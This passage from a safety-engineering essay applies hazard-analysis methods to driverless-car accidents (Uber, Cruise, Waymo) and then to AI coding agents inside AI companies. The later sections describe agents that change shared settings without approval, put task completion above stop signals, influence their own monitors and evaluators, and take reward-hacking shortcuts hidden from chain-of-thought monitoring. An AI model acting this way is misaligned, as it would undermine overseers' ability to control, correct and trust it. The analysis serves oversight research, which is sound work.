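The table is easy to write after the explosion, when the failed assumptions are known. Before an accident, somebody has to choose which of a working plant's thousands of assumptions to watch. People are least likely to write down a belief that seems too obvious to count as an assumption. Indicators therefore work best for catching changes that happen after the analysis, and they help with a shared false belief only if someone has first recognised it as an assumption.

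Assumptions about how people will use a system go out of date in the same way. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose a procedure for monitoring these assumptions. Assessors use a Design Characteristics Diagram and a What's Next Diagram to examine how well a design helps people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios. They record the design's assumptions about its users and the context in which each assumption holds. They repeat the assessment at planned times and whenever a signal suggests that something has changed.

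The drivers who learned to satisfy Autopilot's reminders show why both kinds of review are useful. A designer might have recorded the assumption that a silent reminder makes a driver pay attention. This was much less true by the fourth week than in the first, so a single assessment of new drivers would have been misleading. A sharp rise in silent reminders would have been a reason to recheck the assumption before the next planned review.

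Kurd and colleagues want the software to revise its own limits during operation. In their framework for jet engines, the top layer ranks the current risks, such as a collision or an overheating turbine blade, and writes a "safety policy" that lists which objectives matter most. It then searches for controller settings that satisfy the policy and tests each candidate on a detailed model of the engine. A middle layer applies the chosen settings and requests a new plan when the current plan's assumptions no longer hold. Each plan also has a time limit. If the model predicts when a blade will fail, for instance, the software has to finish reducing the risk before then.

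A system built on Kurd and colleagues' framework would come close to changing its own priorities while it runs, a kind of machine that Leveson's contrast between people and automation leaves out. It could respond to an emergency that no fixed limit suits. But an analyst would then have to examine how the software ranks risks, which fixed limits were supposed to make unnecessary. The framework also relies heavily on an accurate model. A similar system at Moerdijk would have predicted a safe restart if its model had treated the catalyst as inert. Kurd and colleagues present a concept and leave much of the work of proving it safe for later.

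Harel addresses systems whose components disagree about the current situation. He argues that STPA requires analysts to identify too many unsafe control actions in advance, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In his proposal, designers define a limited set of scenarios, each with its permitted actions. While the system runs, every component refers to the same record of which scenario is active. If a component's mode doesn't match that scenario, normal operation stops until the components are consistent again. If the system can't identify which scenario it is in, it switches to a safe mode that allows only conservative actions.

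One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone changed the battery in a GPS unit, which reset it to navigation mode and replaced the target's coordinates with the unit's own position. Under Harel's scheme, the active scenario would have been an attack on a target, so the system would have blocked a command from a unit in navigation mode.

The proposal still requires designers to foresee the scenarios. It also relies on a safe mode, which some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, may not have. Keeping every component synchronised takes time. Harel acknowledges that the proposal still needs a formal definition and empirical tests.

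A check for matching scenarios might have helped at Moerdijk by detecting that the operators were restarting the plant with a control system its designers had configured for normal production. The check could not have detected the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, because the designers and operators had the same understanding of that point and the work instructions reflected it.

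## Driverless vehicles: two accidents and a revised analysis

Designers and operators at Moerdijk shared a false belief, whereas two parts of Uber's self-driving unit worked from different beliefs in 2018. Trainers taught the people supervising the test cars to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and rehearsed this with motorised dummies. But the engineers had built driving software that made no allowance for such pedestrians.

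### The Uber car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel. The table uses the software's data from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

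| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
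| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round, so a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path without them. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was, but she was walking across the road.

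Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software would check the danger and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The car didn't warn the operator that the delay had started. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. In terms of the earlier braking formula, the engineers assigned no value to hitting someone at a lower speed.

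Removing the delay, the best-known detail of the accident, would have made little difference on its own. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Reaching that maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, immediate braking under this limit would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later quadrupled the permitted rate of increase. With the new rate, immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph, which is much less dangerous for a pedestrian.

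The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems after the accident, so they could have kept Volvo's system on earlier, though this would have taken engineering time.

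### What was left to the operator

These choices made the operator the main protection in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also had a second operator in the passenger seat, who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording easier, and could run more test cars.

The operator in Tempe had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control. Her job was an example of one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation, in which a person has to keep watching a machine that seldom needs help. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her streaming account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

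The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. That ranking is reasonable for explaining what went wrong that night, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It is less useful to a hazard analyst, who has to ask whether Uber could have expected its operators to be attentive. Uber had evidence that it could not, because its infrequent checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones in the eleven months to February 2018.

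The trade-offs therefore depended on each other. Engineers accepted slower braking to reduce false alarms, and managers put only one operator in each car so they could run more test cars. Both choices relied on the operator to watch the road, but she was presumably making her own trade-off between watching it and relieving her boredom. An analyst who examined only the braking software could have judged the delay acceptable because the operator was there to compensate for it.

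After the accident, Uber removed the delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the damage, and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't establish how much the delay had helped at 45 mph.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the accident. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

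The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her forward and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she landed, and a front wheel ran over her.

Analysts reach different but compatible conclusions about whether the car should have avoided this, because they use different standards. Exponent compared the car with a reasonable human driver and concluded that the driver probably could not have avoided it either. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) considers what the car's own sensors and brakes allowed, and points out that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane. The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing that lane a few seconds earlier, because its software predicted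 that she would be gone before it arrived.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The software had correctly detected a collision but placed it on the side of the car. Just before impact, the relevant sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software's rule was to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind, but to stay where it was after a front impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

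Exponent also found that the software treated any struck object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman did not change its response. The rule allowed the car to drive on by itself after hitting what it treated as a pedestrian, if it had hit them with its side.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 cars, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million. On that estimate, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

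### The decision to move, with a fixed rule

A short STPA can start from a simplified version of Cruise's rule, which requires the car to reach a safe stopping place after a collision unless the impact was severe. The losses are death and injury. One hazard is that the car moves while a person is under it, against it or in its way. Another is that the car is stopped where traffic may hit it or where it blocks an ambulance. The control action is "pull over".

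| Type | "Pull over" is unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car is standing in fast traffic and nobody is near it |
| Given | A person is under the car or against it |
| Wrong time or order | The car moves before the software or a remote assistant has established where everyone is |
| Stopped too soon | The car halts across two lanes |
| Applied too long | The car keeps going after its wheels meet unexpected resistance |

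Going round the control loop for the second entry gives several causes. The software may put the impact on the wrong side of the car, lose track of a person close to the bumper, or have no sensor that covers the space underneath. Three constraints follow:

1. The car must not move until the software or a person has located everyone it may have hit, including anyone underneath.
2. It must stop at once if its wheels meet unexpected resistance.
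3. It must not rely on the map alone to decide that its present position is unsuitable.

The first constraint would have prevented the dragging, and an analyst can find it without a theory of goals. Koopman recommends a similar constraint and a brief wait for remote help. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, and one of them could hear the bumps.

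### Adding the goals

The fixed-rule analysis doesn't explain why a car would set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, when a person would have looked at the situation if it had waited a few seconds. To explain this, the analyst must consider the goals that compete with staying stopped.

| What to record | Decision to move after a collision |
|---|---|
| Competing goals | Do no further harm to anyone struck, protect passengers and following traffic, keep the road clear, avoid sending out a recovery crew |
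| Their order | After a front impact with a person, staying put comes first; after a side impact like the one recorded here, clearing the lane does |
| Beliefs the order depends on | The software can tell a front impact from a side one, and a person struck by the side of the car won't end up under it |
| What could change the order | Complaints about blocked streets, permit conditions, a passenger in the car, a previous accident |

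The order comes from Exponent's description. The beliefs are inferences, because the published report blacks out most of Cruise's reasons for its pull-over rules. In its recall report, Cruise does say that the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", naming two goals without ranking them.

San Francisco had been writing to the federal regulator since September 2022 about Cruise cars that stopped in traffic lanes, some of which staff had to collect (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Koopman suggests that such criticism could have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly. That is plausible, but no published document establishes it.

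With the goals written down, four more scenarios come into view.

| Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The software correctly registers a side impact with a cyclist, who falls in front of a rear wheel. The rule puts clearing the lane first, and the car drives over them. | After any contact with a person, the car stays put until somebody has looked. |
| After months of complaints about stalled cars, managers cut the wait for remote help from 30 seconds to 3. The car moves before anyone connects. | Nobody may shorten the wait without repeating the hazard analysis, and the company counts every move made before a person has looked. |
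| A remote assistant with several cars waiting approves the move after a glance at a camera that can't see under the car. | The assistant must be able to answer "can't tell", and the car then stays put. |
| After a dragging accident, the company makes every car stay put. One of them stays in the path of a fire engine, or on a fast road with passengers inside. | Designers list the situations in which moving comes first, and who may authorise it. |

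In the cyclist's case, the software has correct information about the collision. Better collision detection wouldn't help, because the mistake is in how the rule uses that information.

Uncertainty about whether someone is under the car creates a related problem. If the software weighs a small chance that someone is there against the disruption of blocking the lane, complaints about blocked lanes can make it more likely to move, just as complaints about needless stops raised the earlier braking threshold. The first constraint from the fixed-rule analysis rules this out only as long as nobody relaxes it. An analyst who knows about the complaints can foresee that they will create pressure to relax it.

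This analysis benefited greatly from hindsight. A person under the car is easy to think of after it has happened, and a strict STPA analyst could fairly say that the cyclist belongs under "flawed control algorithm" and needed no table of goals. The cases of the overloaded assistant and the car that stays put too long are slightly better evidence for the method, because neither happened to Cruise in this accident. But anyone who has just read about one bad trade-off will find others more readily. The extra table does reliably add a list of people whose decisions could undo the constraint. After the accident, Cruise updated the part of the software that both detects a collision and selects the response. It said the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October, but not whether it had changed the detection, the rule or both.

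### Waymo and the school buses

In the next case, the manufacturer itself described the conflict between goals. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until those signals end. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

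Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains why a car could move off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. If the software classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, it could move the car to clear the way. This feature had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began to classify the car as blocking when it should have stayed still.

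A change in the software's predictions made an order of goals harmful that had been harmless until then. This doesn't count as a goal change under the earlier test, because nobody had given either goal a new weight. An analyst who had recorded the order and the predictions it depended on would have had a reason to retest the software around stopped school buses before the release. Without that record, the connection between a prediction update and school buses isn't obvious.

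On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix that stopped its software from ranking the need to keep out of the way above the need to stay still for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already opened an investigation in October, recorded as *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, later asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as requested in a letter listing 19 incidents.

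Incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

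The investigators have not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer, but the incident is still a reason for caution about the Cruise analysis, which relies heavily on waiting for a person to look. The car had stopped correctly before it requested help. A better constraint would let a remote assistant alone decide to keep a car stopped, but require a further check, such as a second look, before the car drives past what may be a loading bus. That would cause more delays, and whoever accepted them would be making the trade-off openly.

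In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry, which is still open, covers 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both accounts can be true, because the later incidents may have other causes, like the one in January, and a citation depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it.

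The recall report attributes the cars' behaviour in the school-bus cases to the new predictions. The more assertive driving near buses was a side effect, and the report doesn't support the idea that Waymo had decided on this change. For a hazard analyst, an unintended change is arguably worse than a deliberate one, because a company that sets out to make its cars more assertive at least knows that it should check the consequences.

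Other recent records involve different problems, not all of them trade-offs. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing what the company described as minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In May, Waymo disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. That could reflect a trade-off, because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, or the software may misjudge the water. Another recall concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed.

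In both of those recalls, Waymo first restricted where its cars could go. According to NHTSA, it responded to the floods by tightening the weather limits and updating its maps. For the construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. These restrictions illustrate the practical case for limiting behaviour. The same approach is harder with school buses, which stop on ordinary streets all over a city, although keeping cars off the road at school times would be a close substitute.

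### What the standards ask for

SAE J3016, the most widely cited document in this field, defines the levels of driving automation and the term "minimal risk condition", the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Cruise's car was trying to reach this state when it dragged a pedestrian towards the kerb. Koopman points out that the term is misleading, since the risk need not be minimal, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. A company can therefore follow its definitions exactly and still have such an accident.

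ISO 21448, from 2022, is closer to what a hazard analyst needs. It deals with hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation, whereas the older ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. Koopman cites ISO 21448 in connection with the Cruise accident because Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Developers following the standard look for shortcomings in how well the system performs and in what its designers specified. The Cruise car's error about where the impact occurred is a shortcoming in performance. A rule that puts clearing the lane above checking for a person would be a shortcoming in specification, and so would Waymo's order of goals. The standard therefore covers bad trade-offs, much as STPA does with its "inadequate control algorithm", but with either one the analyst still has the difficulty of thinking of them.

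UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also calls for companies to track measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. A company could use these measurements to monitor its trade-offs. If the safety case claims that cars stay stopped for school buses, the company can measure how often a car moves off while the lights are still flashing. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025 by noticing a rise in such events, within weeks of the new software reaching most of the fleet.

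Government requirements in the United States were much looser at the time of the Tempe accident. In 2019, the NTSB found that NHTSA's published guidance provided no way to evaluate an automated driving system. The NTSB also called for safety risk management requirements for tests on public roads. In the Cruise and Waymo cases, NHTSA's investigations and the companies' recalls came after the cars had behaved dangerously in traffic. But a company must publicly describe the defect in a recall report, so outsiders know how Waymo's software ranked a waiting bus.

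## AI agents inside the companies that build them

Waymo's engineers traced the way its software ranked a waiting bus to one feature, so the company could describe the behaviour in a recall report. AI companies would find it much harder to explain the behaviour of the agents that write code for them. These agents run on a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. An engineer gives an agent a task in ordinary words, and it plans the work, reads files, runs programs and changes code, sometimes for hours.

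An agent's goals come from several sources. Training rewarded some kinds of behaviour, the company adds standing instructions, the engineer sets the task, and the files the agent reads may contain further instructions or hints. A company can publish how it wants an agent to prioritise these, but no document records the priorities that training produced.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to get a failing test to pass before the afternoon's release. The quickest way is to change a setting that other teams use, but the standing instructions require approval for that and nobody is available to give it. If the agent changes the setting anyway, it may have taken the request as permission, which is a flaw in its process model. Or it may have understood the rule correctly and given more weight to finishing. To find out which, the engineer could rerun the task with the rule restated. If the agent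 now waits, clearer wording may be enough. If it doesn't, the company needs different training or a lock on shared settings. This test can't fully separate the two explanations, because restating the rule may also lead the agent to give it more weight. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

The five entries proposed earlier for recording a controller's trade-offs are harder to fill in for this agent than for braking software.

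| What to record | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Goals and limits | Finish the task, follow the engineer's instructions, keep to the company's rules |
| Their order or weights | Unwritten, and visible only in tasks where two of them conflict |
| What changes them | A new model, further training, edited instructions, text that the agent reads on the job |
| Who may change them | The training team, whoever writes the standing instructions, any engineer who sets a task |
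| What feedback shows a change | The same conflict tasks run on every version, records of actions, the agent's written reasoning |

Training can change how a model ranks its goals without anyone choosing to change it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives a model both direct instructions and hints about what will earn reward. As training to improve its abilities continued, the model increasingly favoured the hints over the instructions. The environment is deliberately artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real work.

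### What the companies have published

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, applies three methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They define control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assume the developer already monitors its agents, has people review the code the agents write, and restricts what the agents can access. They don't estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so there is no past rate to start from.

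| Method | What it examines | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | The published plan for governing the system | Does every control task have someone to do it, and feedback to do it with? |
| STPA | The control structure | When would a command, or its absence, be unsafe, and why would that happen? |
| FRAM | The variability of everyday work | Could ordinary variation add up to a hazard even if the controls work as designed? |

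STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) suits a system known only from a description of how people intend to run it. AI companies publish no single description of that kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from companies' safety frameworks and risk reports and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risk. For each control task, they listed the controller, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Where the documents lacked this information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

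This produced about 50 items on completeness and consistency. The public documents cover monitoring and code review in some detail but are much thinner on who sets the policies. Four control actions have no named executor:

- keeping the rules on the agent's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, with quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
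- reporting incidents to the regulator

The companies may well have people doing all four. The finding is that outsiders can't check, even where the law requires the task.

The documents also name an executive who can expand deployment by letting staff use a model before its full audit is complete. In the paper's table, the same executive may restrict the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. But the documents name no one with authority to pull back a model that staff are already using, which is probably the harder decision because by then their work depends on it. The table lists no feedback for either of the executive's decisions, so an outsider can't tell what would change them.

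### Safeguards built for an earlier model

The STPA uses a small control structure with a safety and security team at the top. Software engineers instruct the agent, which is itself a controller because it changes the company's shared codebase.

One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. One safety constraint is that the safeguards must match or exceed both at all times. A second is that the company must detect any mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle.

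Carlucci and colleagues identify one unsafe control action that leads to this hazard: the safety team stops an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The causes include a slow approval procedure and a delayed warning.

A new model can make a previously acceptable delay dangerous. Suppose a company replaces an agent that makes 10 changes an hour with one that makes 80. Monitoring software flags a problem, and a person looks at the flag 30 minutes later, roughly the delay OpenAI has reported for its own monitoring. Getting approval to stop the agent takes another 15 minutes.

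changes before the stop = changes per hour × hours of delay

In the time the safety team takes to respond to a flag and stop the agent, the old agent would make 7 or 8 more changes, and the new one would make 60. Other software may already be using some of those changes, so stopping the agent no longer undoes the harm, even though the team follows its procedure correctly. To keep to the old number of changes, the team would have to stop the new agent within six minutes. It would be easier to hold back the agent's changes until someone has looked at the flag, but the company would lose some of the speed it bought the new model for.

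A manager who knows this may still delay the restriction because a release is due. In one of the paper's 35 general scenario types, a controller knows the safe action, but taking it would have personal or organisational drawbacks. In another, an agent has learned to put finishing a task ahead of obeying a stop signal. Unlike Harrington's templates, this list covers conflicting goals in machines as well as in people.

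It does so without any added table of goals, which is some evidence that one isn't needed. The researchers used Thomas's newer version of STPA's fourth step, in which analysts ask separately why a controller would act unsafely even with correct feedback. Ten of the 35 types cover such cases. But a language model generated the roughly 250 candidate scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model sorted them into types. People often complain that AI agents put finishing a task above everything else, so the model may simply have repeated that complaint. The entry also doesn't help an analyst work out when a particular agent would ignore a stop signal.

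### When every check loosens together

Hollnagel developed FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which fits his view that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. One function's output may be another's input or control, so variation in one function can spread to others.

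Carlucci and colleagues model six functions. Four cover everyday work: a developer sets tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests determine whether it is accepted, and monitors watch the agent. The other two supply the computing infrastructure and the policies.

The most worrying pattern arises because the policies affect all four everyday functions. Over some months, managers grant exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, and the same pressure for productivity drives them all. Suppose three independent checks each miss one problem in ten, so that together they miss one in 1,000. If each comes to miss two in ten, together they miss eight in 1,000. The company would then miss eight times as many problems, but each team would notice at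 most that its own check was missing twice as many.

The other patterns are as follows.

- **Model swap:** A new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight, but the monitors' settings still suit the old one.
- **Codebase saturation:** The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which people and software judge its later work.
- **Anchored review:** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of assessing the code independently.

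The last of these resembles the nurses' experience with misleading predictions, and it can happen even when the reviewer isn't rushed. A company could easily test for it by hiding the explanation from half its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

FRAM is a method for analysing work as people actually do it, but the researchers had only documents, so the patterns are hypotheses that nobody has yet confirmed with a company's own data. FRAM also treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately works against its controls. It normally assumes that technology varies little, an assumption the researchers had to set aside for a language model.

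The researchers conclude that all three methods turned up problems that tests of the model alone would miss. That is close to true by definition, since a test of a model doesn't examine who may pause it. It doesn't establish whether the problems are real and serious, and the researchers decline to rank them without operational data. The most practical result is a list of figures to track, including the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions to permissions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. The researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some details are sensitive.

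### A wider account of loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, is broader and more abstract than the coding-agent study. It came out six months earlier, in December 2025, and one researcher worked on both. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its controllers keep it within its safety constraints, so every accident, including the Moerdijk explosion, involves some loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. STAMP's wider definition lets analysts learn from small, recoverable cases, but counting those cases wouldn't show how close anyone had come to an irreversible one.

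Barrett and colleagues list how features of AI could break each part of a single control loop. They tried the list on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI flags possible bomb threats in chat messages, and found many entries relevant. The human controller's failings include several trade-offs. An organisation may see that it should switch off an AI system but be unwilling to because its revenue or operations depend on the system. It may also relax a safeguard after a quiet period, taking the lack of accidents as proof that the safeguard was unnecessary.

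This loop always treats the AI as part of the controlled process rather than as a controller, so the AI's goals enter the analysis indirectly. In one scenario, designers want the AI to pursue several goals, but it ranks them differently from what they intended and ignores commands that don't fit its ranking. In another, the AI disobeys because obeying would break a safety constraint, so disobedience isn't always the hazard. The human controller may be wrong about the AI's goals, and the process model can include that error. But the loop has no control algorithm for the AI itself, where an analyst could examine how it weighs one goal against another. The coding-agent study does treat the agent as a controller, so its analysts can ask when writing code or running a command would be unsafe.

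Barrett and colleagues leave several cases open: systems with several AI agents, controllers that combine a person and an AI, AI that modifies its own training, and systems with no single controller. AI developers already have at least the first two.

Suppose one agent, told to cut storage costs, starts deleting the company's activity logs after 5 days instead of 30. Another, told to save staff time, changes the log review from daily to weekly. Either change would be acceptable alone, but with both, some logs are deleted before anyone reads them. An analyst who checked each agent's commands separately would find none of them unsafe, because neither agent's process model includes the other's change. Johnson's STPA-Coordination would be a natural starting point for analyzing the two agents together.

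In the generic developer, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer form a combined controller, in which the AI screens code changes and the human acts on the results. The human is formally in charge, but on a busy day may do little more than approve what the AI has passed. If the AI reviewer is a similar model to the agent that wrote the code, both may miss the same faults. The diagram shows only that the human can overrule the AI, so an analyst should ask how often that happens and whether those decisions are good.

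### Acting on the levels above

A control structure is normally a hierarchy in which regulators constrain companies, company leaders constrain development teams, and those teams constrain the AI agent. An agent with general abilities fits this hierarchy poorly because it can affect any of the levels that are supposed to control it, whether it has its own goals or is only doing what somebody asked.

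An AI agent's ordinary work can affect how AI is controlled. An agent may write the tests that its successor has to pass, or summarise the monitoring data that an executive reads before deciding whether to expand deployment. AI can also influence society's rules for AI by producing political messages and legal arguments. Automating research also removes people who might have noticed a problem, objected to a decision or reported it. These effects can reinforce each other, since a company with fewer people checking its AI may find it easier to hand over more of the checking. Barrett and colleagues mention an extreme version called control inversion, in which the AI comes to control its human controllers.

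People also influence their controllers. Companies lobby regulators, and the clinicians in Harrington's example marked laboratory results as acknowledged before reading them properly. STAMP can represent this influence, because an analyst can always add another arrow to the diagram. The coding-agent study lists a hazard of this type, in which the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data.

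The hierarchy is therefore still usable, but analysts can't assume that its upper levels are independent. For each safeguard, they should find out who wrote it, who maintains it and who supplies the information it relies on. If the agent does all three, the company has one controller, although its diagram shows two. AI can also strengthen the upper levels, for instance by helping a small regulator read far more evidence than its staff could alone, but analysts should check that use in the same way.

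### Written reasoning as feedback

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is unusually valuable feedback for a hazard analyst because it may reveal what the agent is trying to do and what it takes to be true. Investigators seldom get such detailed information from a pilot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model could catch shortcuts in coding tasks far more effectively by reading this reasoning than by watching only actions and outputs. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended.

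Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts can make its written reasoning less reliable as feedback. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about them in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

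If the first figure means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start the numbers change as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A safety team that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a fall of about 10%, although the actual number of shortcuts had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall, though this is only one small run.

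In STPA's terms, the training team is a controller, and penalising the model's reasoning is an unsafe control action because it degrades feedback that the safety team relies on. One plausible loss scenario is that the training team doesn't know the scoring software can read the reasoning. Another is that priorities are unclear. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning) describes three incidents at Anthropic. It also mentions an earlier model, Opus 4, and attributes that case to the company not having decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT.

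The obvious constraint is to score the model without reading its reasoning, but this may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers gave a model puzzles about which objects set off a detector and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer. The penalty did not apply to its reasoning, but in simple settings like this one it affected the reasoning as well. An ordinary penalty on what users see might therefore make the reasoning less informative.

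A fall in worrying statements is therefore ambiguous, as the fall in leaks at Moerdijk was. A company can partly resolve this by giving each new model the same set of tasks with known shortcuts and having checkers inspect the finished code to count how often the model takes one. If that count holds steady while the reasoning mentions shortcuts less often, the safety team has lost feedback, and any safeguard that depends on reading the reasoning needs a new analysis.
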